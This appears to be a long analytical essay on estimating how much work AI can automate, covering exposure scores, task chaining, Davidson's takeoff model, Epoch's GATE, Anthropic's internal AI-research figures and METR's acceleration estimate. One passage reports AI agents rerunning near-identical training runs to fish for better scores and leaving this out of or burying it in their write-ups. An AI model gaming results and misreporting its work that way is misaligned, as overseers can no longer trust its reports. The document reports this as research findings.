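If we applied Svanberg and colleagues' 23% to robots, we would estimate that 7.8% of all work was profitable to automate, 26 times Anthropic's figure. A profitability estimate for one technology can evidently be badly wrong for another. For language models, 23% may well be too low, since another copy of a chatbot costs far less than another robot.

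Cost estimates also go out of date. If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, the 0.3% will take 40 years to reach 10%. A breakthrough in manufacturing could shorten that time considerably. Robots are also becoming more capable, and Anthropic estimates that each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't yet do.

The study also estimates that about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. This total sounds like an automation forecast, but it includes tasks that make up a third of all working time and that people still do more cheaply in nearly every case.

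### Why neighbouring tasks matter

Real tasks are connected, but the total so far counts each one independently. According to 최's report, a robot with a camera can weld, but automating the work around the welding, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. The employer would therefore have good reason to keep the welder, even if most of the welder's tasks looked exposed.

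*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person only has to give instructions at the start and check the result at the end, but if the steps AI can do are scattered, a person has to intervene after each one.

Suppose a report takes six ten-minute steps, and AI can do three of them. Handing work to AI and checking the result takes a person 12 minutes, no matter how many steps AI does in between.

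| Steps AI can do | Person's time without AI | Person's time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 60 minutes | 30 + 12 = 42 minutes | 30% |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 60 minutes | 30 + 36 = 66 minutes | None |

In the second case, the person would do better to ignore the AI and finish in an hour. Both jobs are 50% exposed and have the same exposed steps. They differ only in the order of the steps, which O\*NET's task lists don't record.

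In the model, if AI can do steps 1 and 3 well but is worse than a person at step 2, the employer might still give it all three, because taking the work back for one step would mean an extra handover. Someone rating step 2 alone would assign it to a person. Small improvements in AI can also have large effects when they connect two chains. If AI in the second row of the table learned to do steps 2 and 4, it could handle steps 1 to 5 in one go, and the person's time would fall from 60 minutes to 22. Exposure would rise from 50% to 83%, and the time saved would rise from zero to 63%.

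Demirer and colleagues find evidence for this pattern in real work. AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the steps next to it, and it does less of a job when the exposed steps are spread out.

### When the remaining work limits output

The steps AI can't do may also determine how much the whole process produces. Suppose five people draft contracts and five lawyers review them. Each contract takes four hours to draft and four to review, and everyone works 40 hours a week. Then AI takes over all the drafting.

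| | Contracts a week |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 |
| AI drafts, and only the five lawyers can review | 50 |
| AI drafts, and all ten people can review | 100 |
| The same, but AI's drafts take six hours to review | 67 |

AI does all the drafting in the last three rows, so a task score would be the same for each, yet output stays flat in one and doubles in another. In the second row, the company could still save money by dismissing the five drafters, but it couldn't produce more contracts without more lawyers. AI can also add to the work people keep, as in the last row. Each contract there needs six hours of human time instead of eight, so AI has saved 25% of the labour even though it does a task that used to take up half.

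Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as AI agents produced more work. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now spend time building tools to track what the agents are doing, work that no earlier task list would have included.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which a mistake in any task reduces the value of all the others. The name comes from the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of the finished product equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and people do a task better when they have more time for it.

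Suppose a worker divides her day between two tasks and does each at a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The finished product has a quality of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If AI does the first task equally well, she can spend all day on the second and raise its quality to 0.95. The finished product's quality rises to 0.76, and her remaining task becomes more valuable, so her pay could rise even though AI now does one of her two tasks. If AI did the first task at a quality of only 0.6, the finished product's quality would fall to 0.57, and the employer might do better to leave both tasks to her.

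Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way, because the indices add up tasks as if each could be removed separately. The indices can also understate losses, because a worker who has kept her job only by doing the last remaining task can lose the whole job once AI does that task well enough, even if her exposure score hardly changes.

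## The automation share that takeoff models need

A growth forecast like Acemoglu's needs only one automation share, for the end of the period it covers, but a forecast of AI takeoff needs a series of them to show how quickly the share will rise. Davidson (2023) gives an influential definition of that share in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's framework, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100%.

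Davidson thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks in 2023. In the same year, Eloundou and colleagues found that between 14% and 56% of work tasks were exposed to language models, depending on the rater and the measure. The figures differ mostly because exposure is not the same as automation, and treating the exposure figure as the share of tasks automated would have implied that takeoff had already begun.

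### What it means to "readily automate" a task

In this framework, a cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. Nearly every job includes some. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not the physical labour.

AI could "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish both within a year if they made them a priority, even if none has started. A task doesn't count if AI could take it over only after ten years of reorganisation.

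To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough computing power to run AI in place of every person who does it. Suppose ten million people answer customers' questions, and an AI could do the job as well as any of them, but the world's chips could run only two million copies. AI could readily perform the task, but there would be too few copies to readily automate it. Davidson found that this kind of shortage rarely delays automation in his model. He calculates that by the time anyone could train AI that does every cognitive task, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies.

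The share therefore covers the weights, the part of each task AI can do, and whether using AI is profitable, but not whether employers have adopted it. In a blog post also called *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of AI's impact. He expected capabilities to go from 20% to 100% in about three years. He expected AI's actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if people manage to keep AI's goals in line with their own.

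He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. AI could reach a 5% threshold through one isolated success, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

### From computing power to a share of tasks

Davidson ties the automation share to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms let developers get the same result from a tenth of the computing power, the same chips provide ten times as much effective compute. The unit of effective compute is one arithmetic operation using 2020 algorithms.

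His best guess was that training AI to readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² operations, and that training it to perform all of them would take 10³⁶, or 10,000 times as many. He interpolated the shares between those two points. If the share rises evenly with each tenfold increase in operations, AI could do 40% of tasks at 10³³ operations, 60% at 10³⁴ and 80% at 10³⁵.

The evidence for the size of the compute gap is thin, and none of it comes from exposure scores. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or 90,000 times as much in total. Studies of people suggest a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, and training an AI model ten times as large might take 100 times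 as much compute. Davidson considered any gap from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

How long takeoff lasts depends on the size of the gap and how fast effective compute grows. If effective compute grows by half a tenfold step a year, a four-step gap takes eight years to cross. In the full model, AI also speeds up research and economic growth as it automates more tasks, which shortens the best guess to five years. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median takeoff lasted about three years. After allowing for what the model leaves out, he estimated a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than four months and a 10% chance that it would last more than 20 years.

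The current automation share matters in these runs because Open Philanthropy's model discards any combination of inputs that implies AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. Applying this rule reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Wide gaps are hard to reconcile with low training requirements, because together they imply that AI can already do a lot of work.

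### The automation function in GATE

Epoch AI built a similar function into its own model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025). The share of tasks that AI can automate, f, depends on effective compute, C:

f(C) = f₀, when C is at or below T/10^Δ

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ), when C is between T/10^Δ and T

f(C) = 1, when C is above T

Here f₀ is the share automated at the start, T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and Δ is the gap, measured in tenfold steps. C is based on the largest training run, with an allowance for the AI spending more computing power on each task.

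With the default settings, f₀ is 10%, T is 10^36.5 operations and Δ is about six. The share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches 10^30.5, and then rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase. At 10^33.5, halfway across the gap, it is 55%.

The top end comes from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. That estimate is so uncertain that Epoch AI lets users set T anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

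The 10% at the bottom has two sources. Computing made up about 0.1% of world economic output by the 2000s, which implies that computers had automated 10% of tasks if the rest of the model is right. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the mix of tasks in the US economy shifted by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Neither source is about language models. The 10% includes work that computers automated long ago, so it doesn't contradict Davidson's estimate of under 1% for AI in 2023.

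Epoch AI uses exposure scores only to help set the point where the share starts to rise, and it acknowledges that its evidence for this point is weak. It cites Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings, along with Davidson's report, as predictions that AI could affect a substantial part of work over the next decade. Ten years of growth at recent rates would bring effective compute to about 10^30.5, so the rise begins there. The 2023 rubric didn't include a ten-year period, so the ratings provide little support for that timing. Epoch AI doesn't use the exposed share as a value of f, and the function would be the same if that share had been 30% instead of 50%.

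### Why 31% exposed could be under 1% automatable

The exposed share in the 2023 ratings was 14 to 15% for α (a chatbot alone), 31 to 35% for β and 47 to 56% for ζ (with extra software counted in full). If these were automation shares, AI would have passed the 20% starting point for takeoff on β and ζ, but not on α. If takeoff progressed evenly from 20% to 100%, a share of 56% would mean it was 45% complete.

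This mistake could lead someone to predict either a slow takeoff or a very early one. Davidson's median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. Someone who accepted that date but thought AI had passed 20% by 2023 would expect takeoff to last at least 20 years. If they instead accepted his three-year median for the length of takeoff, they would expect AI to be able to do all cognitive work by 2026.

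Most importantly, the ratings measure time saved, whereas Davidson's share requires AI to replace the people doing the task.

Davidson's share is also a share of cognitive tasks only, while the exposure ratings cover all work, so exposure looks lower by comparison. If 60% of tasks were cognitive and none of the others were exposed, an α of 15% would become 25% of cognitive tasks, and takeoff would already have started by even the most cautious of the three measures.

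Davidson also weights tasks by their economic value, which the exposure ratings don't take into account. High-wage jobs tend to be the most exposed, so weighting by pay would probably raise the exposed share.

Davidson's definition also allows for some software that doesn't exist yet. A task could count if a firm could profitably build the software and rearrange its work around it within a year. α leaves out all such tasks, so it may be too low on this point. ζ may be too high because it has no time limit and no test of profitability.

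Finally, the raters imagined one worker with access to AI and didn't have to consider whether there were enough chips to replace everyone in the occupation. In *GATE*, replacing one person at the hardest tasks takes about 10²⁴ operations a year. The computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025, about 10²⁸ operations a year, would be enough to replace only 10,000 people at those tasks. A high exposure score is no evidence that there are enough chips to automate an occupation, although chips weren't the main obstacle in 2023, when AI couldn't do the hardest tasks at all.

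An imaginary economy with 1,000 equally valuable tasks shows how both figures could be right:

| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,000 |
| Cognitive tasks | 600 |
| Cognitive tasks where AI and new software could halve the time | 470 |
| Of those, tasks where firms could profitably make the changes within a year | 200 |
| Of those, tasks where AI could replace the person | 8 |
| Of those, tasks for which there are enough chips to replace everyone | 5 |

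ζ is 470 out of 1,000, or 47%. The share that AI could readily automate is 5 out of 600, or 0.8%.

The drop from 200 to 8 depends on what counts as one task. Davidson's definition covers any part of a job, so if AI writes a whole first draft and a person checks it, he could count the drafting as a separate task that AI has automated. If chatbots could have halved the time on 15% of tasks in 2023, and all tasks took equally long, they would have saved 7.5% of working hours. Some of that saving would have come from AI doing whole steps by itself. The readily automatable share is then unlikely to have been below 1%, unless nearly all of the saving came from people working faster at each step with AI's help. Either the raters were too generous or Davidson's estimate was too low, and there is some reason to suspect both.

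### Where exposure scores enter takeoff forecasts

It is hard to find a takeoff forecast that clearly treats an exposure score as the fraction of tasks automated. Davidson's model doesn't use exposure scores, and GATE uses them only as weak support for a date. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, depends on them most, but it converts them before treating any work as automated.

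The paper describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. In each path, the share of work that AI does alone is:

share done by AI alone = m × d × ψ

Here m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is the share of the work on those tasks that people do with AI, and ψ (psi) is the share of that work that AI does without a person. If AI can affect contract reviews but lawyers use it for one review in ten, d is 0.1 for that task.

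For mid-2026, m is 14%, which is Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure averaged over occupations. Korinek and colleagues set d at 10%. In late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but firms that use it do so for only some tasks, and only some of the time. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of work done with AI. The last two columns here follow from the paper's inputs:

| | Tasks AI affects | Part done with AI | All work done with AI | All work AI does alone | Cognitive work AI does alone |
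|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7–1.3% | 1.1–2.0% |
| 2030, modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 2030, substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 9% | 14% |
| 2030, extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 27% | 43% |

The mid-2026 figures are ranges because ψ is 0.5 in the modest scenario, 0.75 in the substantial one and 0.9 in the extreme one. The last column divides by 62.4%, the share of workers in what the paper calls cognitive occupations. This group is narrower than Davidson's because it leaves out the thinking done in other occupations, such as plumbing.

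AI does more than 20% of cognitive work on its own by 2030 only in the extreme scenario. Takeoff in Davidson's sense could start before AI does that much, because his threshold depends on what AI could readily do, and these figures cover only the work people give it.

Each step of the conversion makes a large difference. In the substantial scenario, AI lowers the cost of the work it is used for by about 36%, and a quick version of the paper's formula gives a productivity gain of 3.2%. Assuming that people used AI for all the work it affects would raise that estimate to 8.1%.

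The conversion still has weaknesses. The 14% for mid-2026 comes from records of Claude use, but the 2030 values of 20%, 30% and 50% span the range of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Some of the rise between 2026 and 2030 could therefore come from switching between two kinds of score. Observed exposure also counts use that assists people at only half weight, and the model separates assistance from automation again through ψ. Korinek and colleagues call the 14% conservative, partly because of that half weight.

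The 2030 values could also be too low because the ratings are old. Even in the extreme scenario, AI affects only half of all tasks in 2030, close to the highest share that raters in 2023 thought language models and new software could speed up. The paper assumes that AI will eventually affect all work in cognitive occupations, but it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, the median answers about what AI will be able to do by 2030 implied a value of 44%, nearly as high as in the extreme scenario.

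News reports have sometimes confused the work AI affects with the work it does. Brown (2026) separates the two in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reporting that people use AI for 4% of tasks in the modest scenario and 12% in the substantial one. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* describes the substantial scenario as one with AI "performing half of all knowledge work by 2030". That figure probably comes from dividing the 30% of tasks that AI affects by the 62.4% of work that is cognitive, which gives 48% as the share of cognitive work AI could be used for. People use it for about 19% of cognitive work, and AI does 14% alone.

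### Checking the share against money

Davidson's estimate of under 1% comes from the size of the AI market. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that went to labour. AI that automated 1% of the work would add about $500 billion a year, and AI that automated 20% would add about $10 trillion. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which would correspond to automating 0.02% to 0.2% of the work. He allowed that AI might add more to the economy than its revenue, but to reach 1% it would have had to add five times the highest market estimate.

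The world economy has grown since then, so in 2026 AI revenue would have to be somewhat above $500 billion to pass the 1% line and well above $10 trillion to pass the 20% line. AI revenue is far below the second figure, which is about a third the size of the US economy. What AI companies spend on chips and data centres doesn't belong in a comparison with the first figure, because it pays for the ability to run AI rather than for finished work. Adding the price of a chatbot subscription to the cloud bill for running the chatbot would also count the same work twice.

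Korinek and colleagues' inputs allow a version of the check that doesn't depend on revenue. With AI doing or assisting with 1.4% of work in mid-2026, their formula gives a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.38%. In a US economy of about $31 trillion, that is roughly $80 billion to $120 billion a year. One per cent of US labour income is about $190 billion, so by Davidson's rule AI would have automated about 0.4 to 0.6% of the work. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumed 10% for how much people use AI on the tasks it affects. If the true figure were 30%, the result would be 1.3 to 1.9%.

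Both versions measure what people get from AI today, which can be much less than what AI could readily do. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that AI won't have an economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it". Davidson's definition gives firms a year to rearrange their work, but a model released last month can't have earned a year's revenue yet. AI companies may also keep their best systems for their own research instead of selling access to them.

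Another problem with using revenue is that AI is often much cheaper than the work it replaces. If a firm replaces $1 million of clerical work with a $50,000 subscription, the revenue check counts only a twentieth of the automated work. Competition could then halve the price, which would halve the estimated automation share even though AI was doing the same amount of work. *GATE* allows for this, so spending 0.1% of world output on computing can correspond to 10% of tasks automated. Davidson's rule would give 0.2% for the same spending. The two calculations cover different technologies, but they show that a small amount of spending can be consistent with very different automation shares.

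Revenue can also overstate automation, because people pay for AI for homework help, for companionship, or to speed up work they still do. On balance, revenue seems more likely to understate what AI could readily do, especially when capabilities are improving quickly.

A low estimate also affects the length of takeoff in Davidson's model, because he discards any run in which AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy. If the true share in 2023 was 3%, he discarded some realistic runs, many of which had wide gaps. Restoring them would lengthen the median takeoff but could also make it start earlier.

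Total economic output is better evidence that exposure scores don't measure automation that has already happened. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, if AI takes over a share x of the work and people move to the rest, output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level. If AI had actually automated 31% of work by 2023, output would have been at least 45% higher than without AI, but the actual increase was nowhere near that large. This doesn't rule out that AI could have automated a large share of work but hadn't.

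Davidson acknowledges that the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform "will be hard to measure in practice". The share depends on the price at which AI can do each task, and on whether AI has already taken over the tasks around it, which his model leaves out. The list of tasks also changes over time, but he weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so new work such as keeping track of AI agents has almost no weight. AI could perform every task on the 2020 list while people still had new cognitive work to do, or it could automate the new work first and barely change the share.

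## AI's share of the work of building AI

The research and engineering that AI companies do to make better AI is a very small part of the economy, but it matters most to takeoff. Automating half of this research may bring the next model sooner, and that model may be able to automate more of the research, whereas automating half of all invoice processing saves companies money but doesn't improve the AI. Davidson's framework includes this feedback loop, which is partly why its takeoff speeds up.

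Even if each AI model speeds up the research behind the next, progress won't necessarily accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster, but the next improvement takes 30% more work than the last. The next model then takes about 8% longer to arrive. If the improvement takes only 10% more work, the next model arrives about 8% sooner.

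A takeoff forecaster would therefore learn more from an automation share for AI research than from one for any other sector. Anthropic has published three figures that people often treat as this share, but each measures something different.

### Code, research tasks and agent hours

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90%, September 2026 | Code contributions that Claude wrote | All contributions to Anthropic's codebase | Anthropic |
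| 26%, August 2026 | AI research and development tasks that Claude leads | Tasks sampled from Anthropic's internal records | Claude |
| 6 to 1, August 2026 | Hours worked by AI agents that employees direct | Hours worked by employees | Anthropic |

The 90% comes from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the same filing reports that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level. If the increase was exactly 45-fold and Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the human-written part was 4.5 times an engineer's total daily output in 2024. If Claude wrote 98%, the human-written part was 0.9 times that output. So "over 90%" is compatible with people writing much more code than they used to, or slightly less. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du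 code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applies the percentage to Claude's own code instead of the company's.

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude investigated how people do the tasks in each category and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude grader then gave each category a level from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement).

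The levels come from Epoch AI, which made an O\*NET-style list of more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

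This figure is much closer to an automation share than the code figure, because it covers the rest of research as well as programming. But a person still does some of the work on tasks Claude "leads", as with tasks labeled "automation" in Claude's usage data. The share of tasks also equals the share of working time only if the tasks Claude leads take as long as the others. The grader, also a Claude model, had far more to go on than a one-line task description, but the figure would be too high if it overrated AI's contribution.

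The agent-hour ratio counts only agents that employees direct, not those that run by themselves, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. With both kinds included, agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports that the ratio for employee-directed agents within the research organisation was 19 to 1 in August.

At 6 to 1, agents account for 86% of the hours worked, but that is not AI's share of the work. If a faster model did the same jobs in half the time, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1 even though AI was doing just as much. If an employee gave one problem to three agents and kept the best answer, three agents' hours would go into one result. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone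 on the road to self-improving AI*. Anthropic's researchers have probably not automated six times as much of their work as OpenAI's have.

### From a share of time to a gain in speed

The output formula from Davidson's simplest model also works for a single researcher. If AI removes a fraction s of the working time, each piece of research takes 1 − s times as long as before, so:

output per person = 1/(1 − s)

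If coding takes 30% of research time and AI removes 90% of that:

s = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

output per person = 1/(1 − 0.27) = 1.37

Suppose coding takes 30% of a researcher's time, and AI cuts that time by 90% by writing 90% of the code. The researcher then gets 37% more done. Output would rise tenfold only if AI removed 90% of the whole job. Even if coding took no time, output would rise only to 1/0.7 = 1.43 times its old level. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

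Time spent supervising AI reduces the gain. At Anthropic, the share of "meta-work", such as managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. In the example, if supervision took 12% of the researcher's old working time, s would fall from 0.27 to 0.15 and the gain from 1.37 to 1.18.

By the same formula, output would be 1.35 times as high if the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none. If AI also made people twice as fast at the other 74%, the time for each unit of research would fall to 0.37 hours and output would be 2.7 times as high. AI could therefore raise output more by helping with the tasks people still lead than by leading tasks itself.

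### When people change what they work on

The formula assumes that people spend the time they save on the same mix of work as before. But people rarely keep the same mix once part of the work becomes faster. A researcher who can code ten times as fast might test five ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one is best.

Economists often model this by multiplying the inputs together:

research output = code^0.3 × other work^0.7

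In this model, the researcher keeps spending 30% of the time on coding and gets ten times as much code. Output rises by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2.0, compared with 1.37 when the mix is fixed. The extra code partly makes up for the work that AI hasn't sped up.

Anthropic's figures fit poorly with a fixed mix. If every unit of research needed the same amount of code, and coding had taken 30% of the time, the amount of code per person could have risen by a factor of at most 1.43. It rose by a factor of more than 45, so people must be using much more code for each piece of research, or using much of the code for something else. The multiplied model would give a gain of 45^0.3, or about 3.1 times, if all of the new code were as useful as the old, and about 1.6 times if only a tenth of it were.

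The shift can also leave people with less than 1.37 times the output. If they spend all the time they save on code that nobody needs, their useful output doesn't rise. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code".

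Some evidence suggests that the new code has some value. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 Anthropic engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose considerably. The adopters' colleagues deleted or reversed AI-written code no more often than human-written code. But the engineers did not adopt agents at random, and code can stay in place for years without being very useful.

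### A research project with no human researcher

Another way to measure how much AI research AI can do is to give it a whole project. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method for language models, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI agent got 3,000 hours on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

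OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A generous count would put the figure at 35%, but Sol's method also made training slower (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The small improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026), which has the same title. Owen and Bye treat that as no improvement in their shorter account.

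These percentages measure results, so they aren't automation shares either. Once the test began, AI did all of the work and produced 15% or 2% of the benefit. A company could also give AI all the work on a real project, get a small fraction of the benefit, and truthfully report that AI had done 100% of the work.

The agents also made their results look better than they were. Both reran nearly identical training runs, which raises the odds of getting a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A person would have to check everything these agents reported, and a count of AI-written code leaves out the time that takes.

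Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried the same approach but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out a research idea, as well as having one, is still a bottleneck.

The test covers one invention, and companies have stronger unreleased models. It is good evidence that the public models of mid-2026 couldn't replace a research team on this kind of project, but weaker evidence about how much those models speed up a team that gives them smaller jobs and checks the results.

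### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The best evidence on AI's share of the work of building AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

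The doubling applies to well-defined tasks. METR measured it by comparing how quickly Anthropic's scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rise now with how quickly they rose before. This only works if a one-point gain represents as much progress for a strong model as for a weak one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. METR based its conclusions partly on stronger evidence that outsiders can't examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

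The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, used the assessment to estimate how much of the speed comes from AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its contribution is 2^0.8 = 1.74 times if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add.

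By the earlier formula, a gain of 1.7 times would mean that AI had removed 41% of the working time. But the formula is about output per person, and AI progress also depends on computing power. Lifland and colleagues say that speeding up progress by 1.7 times is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much the effective amount of researchers' time has to increase for overall AI progress to double in speed. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. AI assistance mainly affects the algorithms, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the effective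 amount of researchers' time has to rise by the square of that speed-up, which is four to nine times. Improvements also become harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

| Assumed gain per researcher | Working time AI would have to remove |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times (if only people's time mattered) | 41% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 9 times | 89% |
| 10 times | 90% |

The same observed pace can therefore imply that AI has removed less than half of the work or nearly all of it, depending on how much computing power matters. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with the 26%. If the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of the time and now took none, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. Either AI helps enormously with those tasks, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

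Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra notes is close to her estimate. Self-reports have risen quickly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited an April survey in which Anthropic staff reported an average gain of four times for coding. It also cited a METR experiment that found a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Reviewing another Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The figure of 12 times is better read as a sign that staff feel much faster, rather than as a measurement of the gain.

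### How close a feedback loop might be

People who think a feedback loop is near put more weight on the trend than on the current level. In six months, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI could already automate "a major component of AI R&D". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

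The formula also partly supports this view, because most of the gain comes from removing the last of the working time. Increasing the share of working time removed from 26% to 50% raises output per person from 1.35 to 2 times its original level, while increasing it from 90% to 95% raises output from 10 to 20 times that level. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that a large one won't come soon.

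In the AI Futures Project's November update, every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Their biggest single reason was METR's assessment. Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 was below 4% even in their fastest model.

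The opposing view is that the shares mostly describe work that was easy to hand over, and are a poor guide to the steps that still need people. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person's input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives the 80% as a share of delays rather than session time, which would make the finding less dramatic. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also reads the company's report as showing that agents wait longer than they work.

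An idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer, so time agents spend waiting for people isn't necessarily a loss. Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But the waiting suggests that doubling the number of agents wouldn't double the amount of research, because the new agents would wait for the same people. If human attention is the limit, the agent-hour ratio could rise from 6:1 to 60:1 with little effect on the pace of progress.

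AI also seems to be getting better at the remaining steps. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude matched a researcher's judgment about what to do next at difficult points in a project 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Epoch AI's test suggests that the public models still could not handle a long series of such decisions a few months later.

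METR's estimate is better evidence for a feedback loop than any of the three shares, because it measures how fast the models improve instead of who did the work. It doesn't show that the loop will sustain itself. That will happen only if each round of improvement speeds up research by more than the next round's added difficulty slows it down. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance, or to rule one out.

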